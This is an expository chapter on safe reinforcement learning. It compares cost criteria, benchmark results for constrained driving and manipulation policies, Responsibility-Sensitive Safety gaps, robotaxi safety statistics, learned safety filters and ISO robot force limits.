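In published experiments, the reward lost to a safety limit depends heavily on the algorithm. *CORE-RL* tested four policies on a navigation task with slightly noisy actions, running each 10,000 times. A run failed if its cost exceeded 100 or the robot missed the goal. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm that CPO builds on, earned a reward of 27.0 and failed in 12.1% of runs. With a Lagrange multiplier, it earned 21.7 and failed in 3.1%. For PPO, the multiplier reduced the reward from 26.5 to 11.1, but the failure rate fell only from 10.9% to 8.1% because the robot missed the goal more often. *CORE-RL* trained each policy only once, so retraining could give different figures.

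The safer TRPO policy was not robust to a changed environment. When *CORE-RL* added stronger noise to the policy's sensor readings and none to its actions, the share of runs over the cost budget rose from 2.1% to 15.2%, and the reward fell to 1.0.

Giving up reward does not always reduce the worst outcomes. On the easiest navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming tested, only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but its reward was just 2.9. Three other algorithms earned rewards of about 25.5 each, with average costs around twice the limit. Yet in the costliest tenth of trajectories, CPO's average cost was 139, higher than the 110 to 134 for those three.

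A loss caused by scarce data can disappear as records accumulate, as it did for Galesloot and colleagues' shielded policies on the frozen lake.

### Choosing a criterion

The table compares the four criteria. Its last column shows how much less reward the robot earns per trip than the 10 it would earn without a limit. These figures assume that the robot can choose only between the busy aisle and the detour, and that the operator knows the true collision rate.

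| Criterion | What it promises | What must be known | Usual failure | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, limit 0.5 | The average cost stays within the limit | The average cost, including rare, very costly accidents | Many harmless trips offset a few disasters | 2 |
| Chance constraint, α = 0.001 | At most one trip in 1,000 exceeds the threshold | How often trips exceed the threshold | The data contain too few violations to estimate their rate | 3.8 |
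| Worst case over outcomes | No possible trip violates the condition | Every possible outcome | The model omits an outcome, or no useful policy qualifies | 4 |
| Worst case over models, collision rate up to 4%, limit 0.5 | The average cost stays within the limit in every model in the set | A set that contains the true environment | The set misses the true environment, or is so large that the policy becomes overcautious | 3 |

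**Severity.** An expected-cost limit suits harms that add up and that money can repair, such as floor wear or dented packaging. It counts ten dents that cost 5 each the same as one accident that costs 50, which makes sense for harms like these. A chance constraint is better when harm begins at a threshold, such as a battery running out before the next charging station. It is a poor choice on its own when violations differ greatly in severity, because making a robot's permitted collisions gentler does not help satisfy the constraint.

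A worst-case constraint is easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step. A rover stuck in sand may be lost for good, so avoiding all doubtful ground is reasonable if there is another route. Medicine fits the criterion less well, because most treatments carry some risk and so does withholding them. A rule that allowed no chance of harm could leave the doctor with no permitted action.

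**Number of exposures.** A collision probability of 0.001 per trip may be acceptable for a machine that makes one trip. At the same probability, a warehouse whose machines make 1,000 trips a day would average one collision a day and have at least one on 63% of days. The operator may therefore want to limit the chance of any collision over the whole period of use. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that N future trips have at least a 95% chance of passing without a collision, the operator needs about 58N collision-free test trips.

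Expected cost becomes more informative as the number of trips grows. If the robot uses the busy aisle on 500,000 of a million trips, it will have about 10,000 collisions, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 200, so the operator can budget for it. But more trips do not average out an error in the estimated collision rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the total could be anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000. The operator of a large fleet therefore has more reason to guard against the worst plausible model, because the same error affects every robot that runs the policy.

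The detour is a safe fallback that earns 6, so a complete ban on the busy aisle reduces reward by only 4 per trip. If the detour earned 9.9, the ban would reduce reward by 0.1, and collecting thousands of aisle records to avoid that loss would hardly be worthwhile. Without a detour, the only way to rule out collisions would be to leave the robot parked. A test that can return "no solution found" also depends on a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers have to accept some probability of failure and work to reduce it.

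A designer can also use different criteria for different harms. The warehouse robot could have a fixed speed limit near people, a chance constraint on collisions and an expected-cost limit on wear. The speed limit would make the remaining collisions less harmful, because a robot moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

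## Autonomous driving

A self-driving car needs several safety criteria at once. It should almost never hit a pedestrian and should rarely brake hard enough to hurt a passenger. Drifting briefly over a lane marking matters much less.

### Traffic rules as constraints

In a simple formulation, the reward is progress along the route, and the cost is 1 at every step in which the car collides, leaves the road or breaks the speed limit. Ten steps of slight speeding then count the same as ten steps of contact with another vehicle. Giving each kind of violation its own cost and cost limit avoids this.

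*DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a way of improving driving models and their training data together, treats driving rules as hard constraints. Each rule has an indicator for whether it applies. For example, "stop before the line" applies at a red light but not at a green one. Preferences among permitted actions, such as how to weigh comfort against speed, belong in the reward.

This formulation works only if the car recognises when a rule applies. Driving is partially observed, so the policy receives sensor readings rather than the full state of the road. If the sensors miss a red light, the indicator stays off and the software does not count driving through the light as a violation.

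### Results in simulated traffic

The MetaDrive simulator is the standard offline test for driving and provides nine of the 38 tasks in the DSRL benchmark. Each task pairs an easy, medium or hard road with one of three traffic densities. According to *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cost comes from collisions and off-road driving. Liu and colleagues collected 9,000 trajectories for these tasks from policies trained in the simulator, so the data contain no human driving.

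In early 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared methods at a cost limit of 5, with three training runs per task and 20 test trajectories per run. FISOR, which is designed to keep the car inside the feasible region, had an average reward of 0.36 and a normalised cost of 0.25. CPQ, which filters out actions with a high predicted cost, had a similar cost of 0.24. But its reward of −0.06 was lower than that of any recorded trajectory, so its cars probably hardly moved. COptiDICE, which reweights recorded actions, had a reward of 0.63 but a normalised cost of 10.26, about ten times the limit.

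The table adds results at the benchmark's usual limits of 10, 20 and 40. These come from Liu and colleagues, Brahmanage and Kumar, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). CAPS learns several policies and switches between them as the remaining budget shrinks. Koirala and colleagues' method, LSPC, first learns to generate low-cost actions like those in the data, then searches among them for high reward.

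| Method | Reward / normalised cost at limit 5 | Reward / normalised cost at limits 10, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0.63 / 10.26 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| Imitation of all data | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| CDT | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ | −0.06 / 0.24 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.36 / 0.08 |
| CAPS | – | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | – | 0.69 / 0.81 |
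| LSPC, original paper | – | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| LSPC, as re-run by Brahmanage and Kumar | – | 0.74 / 1.24 |

Because the limits differ, COptiDICE looks much safer in the second column, but both figures correspond to roughly 50 units of cost per trajectory.

Budget-conditioned reachability earned almost twice FISOR's reward and stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but its normalised cost was about ten times FISOR's. Part of its reward also depends on the simulator. Brahmanage and Kumar describe MetaDrive's transitions as deterministic, so they used a version of their method that tracks the exact remaining budget. Their version for random outcomes earned a reward of 0.48 at a cost of 0.52. A real car would need that version because other drivers are unpredictable.

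LSPC's two results differ because the researchers chose the final policy differently. According to Brahmanage and Kumar, the original paper tested the policy every 20,000 steps during a million steps of training, so it could report the best of about 50 versions. Such testing requires a simulator, which an operator with only recorded data may not have. When Brahmanage and Kumar selected policies in the same way for both methods, both met the limit in every environment.

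Imitating only safe driving did not reliably produce a safe policy. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the trajectories that met the cost limit. Its cost averaged 0.58 times the limit, but was 3.25 times the limit on the hard road with sparse traffic.

In newer work, high reward still tends to come with high cost. *DexDICE* reports results for eight methods on the medium road with average traffic, and the three with the highest returns also had the highest costs.

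None of the benchmark's cost limits would be acceptable on a public road. Even FISOR averaged a cost of 1.25 per trajectory. If each step in a collision or off the road has a cost of 1, that is more than one such step per trajectory.

### Learning from real traffic

Human driving logs contain far fewer accidents than the MetaDrive data. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in about 530,000 miles. At that rate, a log of 100,000 miles has an 83% chance of containing no reported crash. Speeding is much more common, so the same log can provide plenty of evidence about speeding and almost none about crashes. Logs also usually lack a cost column, so the designer has to calculate costs from recorded positions, speeds and maps, and errors in these carry over into the costs.

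Some researchers use logs to supply realistic traffic for a simulator. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used 500 short scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The policy drove one car while the surrounding vehicles initially followed their recorded paths. Training then added adversarial scenarios to produce rare, dangerous encounters. The safety cost was binary, and a separately trained policy took over when the method triggered an intervention.

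The paper ran *closed-loop* tests, in which the policy's actions affect what it faces next, in both normal and adversarial traffic. In the four cases it illustrates, the danger signal rose sharply as the car entered a critical interaction, but these cases do not show how often the signal would miss a danger. A collision rate measured in adversarial scenarios also cannot be used to check a chance constraint for ordinary traffic, because those scenarios do not show how common danger is.

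Another weakness of replayed traffic is that the vehicles follow fixed paths and do not react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it even though a real driver would have slowed down. A policy that needs others to make room may also collide more often in replay than on the road. Conversely, replay cannot reveal crashes caused by another driver reacting badly to the policy's manoeuvre.

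*DRIVE* (2025) infers constraints from demonstrations. Its maps of forbidden areas were scattered at first, but by the sixth round of training they had begun to line up with real obstacles. However, drivers can avoid places that are not dangerous. If they never used the hard shoulder in the demonstrations, a learned constraint might forbid it even in an emergency.

The paper compared four methods on two recordings from inD, a dataset of traffic at German intersections. The violation rate for the speed and dynamics constraint rose from 7.5% on the first recording to 32.2% on the second for a method labelled "Beam", and from 2.9% to 5.6% for CPO. None of the methods violated the acceleration limit. These increases within one dataset suggest that good results at one location may not carry over to another.

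### A worst-case rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS relies on explicit assumptions about other drivers instead of a learned estimate of danger. It defines safe distances for situations such as following and merging, and specifies how a car must respond when a distance becomes too short. If all road users follow the rules and the physical assumptions hold, they do not collide. A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash if someone else breaks them, but it is not to blame under RSS.

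For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

gap = vt + ½pt² + (v + pt)²/(2b_rear) − u²/(2b_front)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and t the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to p before it responds, and then brakes by at least b_rear. The front car brakes by at most b_front. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

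Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Let t be 0.5 seconds, p 2 metres per second squared, b_rear 4 and b_front 8. Then

gap = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 16 metres is enough. If a wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 86 metres.

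RSS is a worst-case constraint over outcomes within stated bounds. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the reasoning and dispute a specific number. The main objection is that real events can fall outside the bounds. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, a car following at 58.2 metres and braking at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 18 metres per second. More cautious bounds would prevent this collision but require a gap of 97 metres, which other drivers would keep filling in dense traffic. The formula also assumes that the car measures distances and speeds correctly.

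### Limiting the risk instead

A chance constraint would account for how often drivers brake hard. Suppose the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared in 99% of emergency stops. With the other values unchanged, a gap of 45 metres is enough for those stops. The car can follow 13 metres closer than under RSS, but the gap may be too short in up to 1% of emergency stops. If the car meets one such stop every 10,000 miles, this will happen about once in a million miles. Many of these failures would be minor, because the cars would touch only at the end of braking.

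A chance constraint with a 1% tolerance allows a deliberate trade between risk and traffic flow, but the probability has to be estimated from data on rare events and may vary with conditions. If hard braking is more common near schools, a following gap based on the overall average would be too short there. The people exposed to the risk include pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose the tolerance.

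Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that statistical validation takes too much driving. They estimate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that a software change would require starting again. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this testing for its driving rules because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Engineers still need statistics to estimate how often the sensors fail or another driver breaks those assumptions. A car can therefore use RSS for planning and a probabilistic limit on perception errors.

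A filter that enforces a safe distance also needs an accurate model of its own car. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. It required a gap of 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, which is 40.5 metres at 25 metres per second. With the other values from the RSS example, this gap would be enough only if the front car never braked harder than about 5.5 metres per second squared.

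The study used 12 finished controllers: eight from offline reinforcement learning, three from imitation and one from a conventional driving model. Each ran in a simulator under changes such as a heavier car, an uphill road or a weaker response to the controls. A filter made the smallest change to the controller's action that would meet the filter's safety conditions. The table shows how many of the 2,400 runs kept the required gap at every step.

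| Filter | Runs that kept the gap |
|---|---|
| One assumed model of the car | 1,785 (74.4%) |
| Conformal margin, updated during the run | 2,262 (94.3%) |
| Eight possible models at once | 2,375 (99.0%) |

No run with any filter ended in a collision, so the differences concern the safety margin. The eight-model filter had an advantage because its models included every tested combination of weight, slope and control response. In a separate comparison, the conformal filter took 21% less computing time than the eight-model filter but kept the gap in 161 of 180 runs, compared with 170 for the eight-model filter. Zhou and colleagues gave all the filters exact positions and speeds from the simulator. They state that updating the margin during a run does not automatically preserve the conformal guarantee.

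### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, by the same formula as for violation-free trials (about 3 divided by the rate). That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

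It takes much less driving to demonstrate safety for more frequent harms. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven about as many miles as the RAND figure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covers a complete commercial service and does not show that FISOR or any other algorithm tested in MetaDrive would be safe on the road.

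By a rough estimate from the RAND rates, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries and 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave 37 injuries, a difference far too large to be chance. But even with no improvement over human drivers, there would be a 21% chance of seeing at most one death. A large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but this mileage alone is not enough to determine how large it is.

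The RAND calculation also assumes a constant fatality rate, although a fleet's total mileage combines different software versions, cities and types of road. A new version may be safer than earlier ones, but the miles they drove do not prove that it is.

### Cars in a closed construction zone

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to *Fortune*, several of them had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

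These events are consistent with the 82% figure because an injury-crash rate excludes cases where a car enters a closed road and hits nothing. A following-distance rule would not prevent these cases either, since a car can keep a safe gap while driving into a construction zone. Respecting closures must be a separate constraint with its own measurements.

The average crash rate can also be low even when the rate in unusual conditions is high. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, which would be 2,700 of Waymo's 270 million miles. Even if the injury rate there were 100 times the human average, the expected number of injuries in closures would be only 0.2, which would hardly change the overall rate.

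Failures in such places may also cluster, because several cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same road closure before the operator can intervene.

Ordinary driving is a very slow way to collect evidence about road closures. Showing with 95% confidence that the injury rate in closures is no higher than the human average would take 3.9 million injury-free miles through them. If one mile in 100,000 is through a closure, the fleet would have to drive about 390 billion miles in total. Engineers can collect evidence faster by staging closures on a test track or in a simulator, with different signs, cones and police vehicles, but the result then depends on how closely the staged closures resemble real ones.

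## Robotic manipulation

In driving, almost any contact can count as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) simulates an arm that lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, as long as neither falls over. Requiring the arm to keep a minimum distance from the red blocks would make the task impossible.

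Spilling, tearing and crushing are also hard to express as a formula. Whether a bag of sweets spills depends on its stiffness, how full it is and where the gripper holds it, and the robot often has to judge these from camera images alone. But people can recognise a spill in a picture, so researchers train safety filters on labelled images.

### A filter learned from camera images

The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built has three learned parts:

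1. A *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state for any action.
2. A failure classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is positive if the image looks safe and negative if it shows a failure.
3. A safety critic learns a reachability value V(z) from these scores, as in FISOR but with the sign reversed, so a negative V means that no action can prevent a failure. A safety policy learns the actions that keep this value highest.

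The critic and the safety policy train entirely on the world model's predictions, without further trials. In use, the task policy proposes an action and the world model predicts its result. If V at the predicted result is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

In one recorded sequence, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

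Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with a risk critic from the CMDP literature, which estimates the discounted probability of a violation. Both methods used the same world model and classifier. The table shows the results of 50 simulated runs of each.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
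| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter's main advantage was that the robot still finished the task. It had only one fewer violation per 50 runs than the stricter risk critic. Nakamura and colleagues report two thresholds for the risk critic but only one for their own filter, so the table does not show whether the filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

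### Keeping sweets in the bag

They then tested the method on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled. A person labelled the images that showed failures.

To get a task policy that would reliably spill, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

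The improvement is probably real, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the filtered spill rate is about 8% to 55%. The filter also depends on the bag behaving as it did in the data. It prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but not with classic or peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong.

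### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Gaps in the data can make such a filter too cautious or too confident. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never turned right, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would avoid a collision. Gaps are more dangerous when the data lacks failures. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a car enters a forbidden area absent from the data, and the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe position. This is a form of the extrapolation error that affects cost critics.

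UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, UNISafe counts the predicted state as a failure, like a toppled block. The reachability value then also accounts for actions that would lead to unfamiliar states several steps later.

Seo and colleagues tested the UNISafe filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They trained on 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and ran each method from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter for known failures only and in 20% with UNISafe. However, compared with the known-failure filter, UNISafe raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%, so safe successes increased only from 68% to 72%. With a filter trained using COMBO, an offline algorithm that relies on pessimism alone, the arm failed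 as often as with no filter.

UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, using 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of which were failures. In replays of 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses a danger, because the recordings contain no unfamiliar situations. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

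All these filters have a fixed definition of failure, and changing it normally requires training a new critic. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one critic for many possible failures, and the user chooses among them at run time by providing an image of what the robot must avoid.

### Dangers the camera cannot show

More recordings do not help if the sensors do not capture the quantity that determines safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with two cooking-like tasks on a real robot arm.

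In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72 °C. A filter with an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but a filter with only a colour camera failed to do so in 17 of 20. A classifier's accuracy on the colour images was 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally. Its raw accuracy was higher, at 87%, because most of the images were safe.

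Such a filter can go badly wrong. In one simulation, a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but the colour camera showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The safety policy learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where the damage stayed invisible.

Kim and colleagues found that the infrared camera was needed only during training. They trained a world model that received colour images and also predicted the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it still could not determine how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier and less consistently, at roughly 67 °C on average instead of 71 °C.

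The second task was to avoid spilling rice from an opaque bottle that might be full or empty. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. For this task, the filter simulated the next 16 actions and stopped the arm if the predicted probability of a spill reached a threshold. It had no reachability critic. With colour images alone, the world model put this probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

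Kim and colleagues corrected the overconfidence by calibrating the threshold on 50 runs that had ended in spills. They aimed to let through at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. By the usual rank argument, this puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted spill probabilities (6/51 is 11.8%). The threshold was 2% for the colour camera and 24% for the camera with touch. The table shows how often the robot poured in 50 new trials of each kind.

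| Sensors | Full bottle (a spill) | Empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration gave both filters the same spill rate, close to the target. The better sensor increased the reward because the robot could pour from an empty bottle more than three times as often. The 12% applies only when the task policy is about to cause a spill. A task policy that tilts the bottle faster would need a new calibration.

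### Constrained vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a mug and pick it up", into robot actions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the training of such a model as a CMDP and solves it with Lagrange multipliers. It defines five kinds of violation: getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, making precariously placed objects fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost, so knocking a knife off a table counts the same as a bump in a corner.

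The cost limit was 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a version trained only for task success, had reached. The table compares the two.

| Task | Success: FLaRe / SafeVLA | Cost per trajectory: FLaRe / SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 86.5% | 12.4 / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 92.8% | 7.1 / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 63.7% | 43.4 / 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success did not fall. But a limit set relative to an unsafe baseline can be very permissive, and the robot still averaged eight units of cost per trajectory on the hardest task. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the scene, this average rose to 15.3, well above the limit.

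Training was online and took 15 to 25 million steps in simulated homes, so the robot could cause any number of accidents. These accidents were useful, since the safety cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9 when Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the special hazards. They also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles, but give no failure rate.

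*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the multiplier on total cost with a reachability critic. As in FISOR, reward counts only in states that the critic classifies as safe. The critic learns from a vision-language model that scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, so nobody has to label individual images. Tayal and Nambi report 57% less cost than SafeVLA across five simulated tasks, although their per-task results add up to a 55% reduction. On a tabletop reaching task, cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5, and the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 34% to 45%. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

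*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closest to offline learning. For each group of four tasks, it trains a video world model on a fixed set of 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions, and then improves the policy inside that model. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. A trajectory with a predicted contact probability of 1 at three steps and 0 at all others would therefore be within the limit, at 3/16, or about 0.19. The method's collision-free success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, but the two were about level when obstacles were in places it had not trained on. It also had the highest average success on five tasks with a real arm, after further training on 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. All the collisions in its training data were therefore simulated.

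*VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone makes safety a soft objective, because nothing enforces a boundary when the robot runs. It adds a control barrier function, which V-OCBF also uses, to correct the model's actions at run time. *VLSA* reports a 59% improvement in obstacle avoidance and a 17% increase in task success. According to *SafeDojo*, however, such a layer needs precise geometry and camera calibration. It also requires a danger with a shape and a position, such as a nearby bowl rather than an imminent spill.

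### Engineering limits for people nearby

All of these failure rates would be unacceptable if each failure meant the robot hitting a person. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements that apply whatever policy the robot runs. Its 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

**Speed and separation.** The robot must stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is how far the person and the robot each travel while the robot reacts and brakes, plus allowances for measurement error and for reaching past the sensor. The usual assumption is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then slows at a constant rate to a stop in another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the distance is 0.89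 metres before allowances.

If a robot is allowed to touch a person, the force and pressure must stay below limits set for each part of the body. The 2016 specification limits sustained force to 140 newtons on the hand or chest and 65 on the face, and permits twice as much on the hand or chest in a brief impact. Pressure has separate limits because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a pad with an area of 10 square centimetres, and 1,000 through an edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres.

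Force limits can make a robot slow. If a collision with a person's chest behaves like an 8-kilogram mass hitting a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force in newtons is √(8 × 25,000), or 447, times the speed in metres per second. A limit of 280 newtons then caps the speed at 0.63 metres per second.

These limits, like the safe following distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, protect people only within stated bounds. Someone running towards the robot at 3 metres per second would exceed those bounds. The limits also do not cover failures at the task, so an arm can meet all of them and still crush a tomato, overheat wax or pour rice on the floor. A learned filter can reduce such failures, but only those that its sensors and data reveal.

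### Combining the two

An engineer can layer the methods. The trained policy proposes an action, the learned filter checks it for spills and breakages, and a separate safety controller enforces speed, distance and force limits on the resulting action. The safety controller has to come last so that no error in a neural network can make the arm exceed the limits. The filter can then have a failure rate of several percent, provided the operator can tolerate the failures it misses. Hot liquids and sharp tools do not meet this condition because they can injure someone even when the arm moves slowly and gently, so they need physical protection, such as a lid or a guard.

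The layers can also conflict. If a person walks up while the pan of wax is on the hotplate, the safety controller stops the arm, and the filter can no longer use it to lift the pan. The same signal should therefore switch off the hotplate. Speed limits can also make the safety critic wrong. If the critic trained with an arm that could move at 1 metre per second and the controller allows only 0.63, the arm will be too slow to prevent failure in some states that the critic rates as safe. The critic therefore has to train under the same limits that the robot will have in use.
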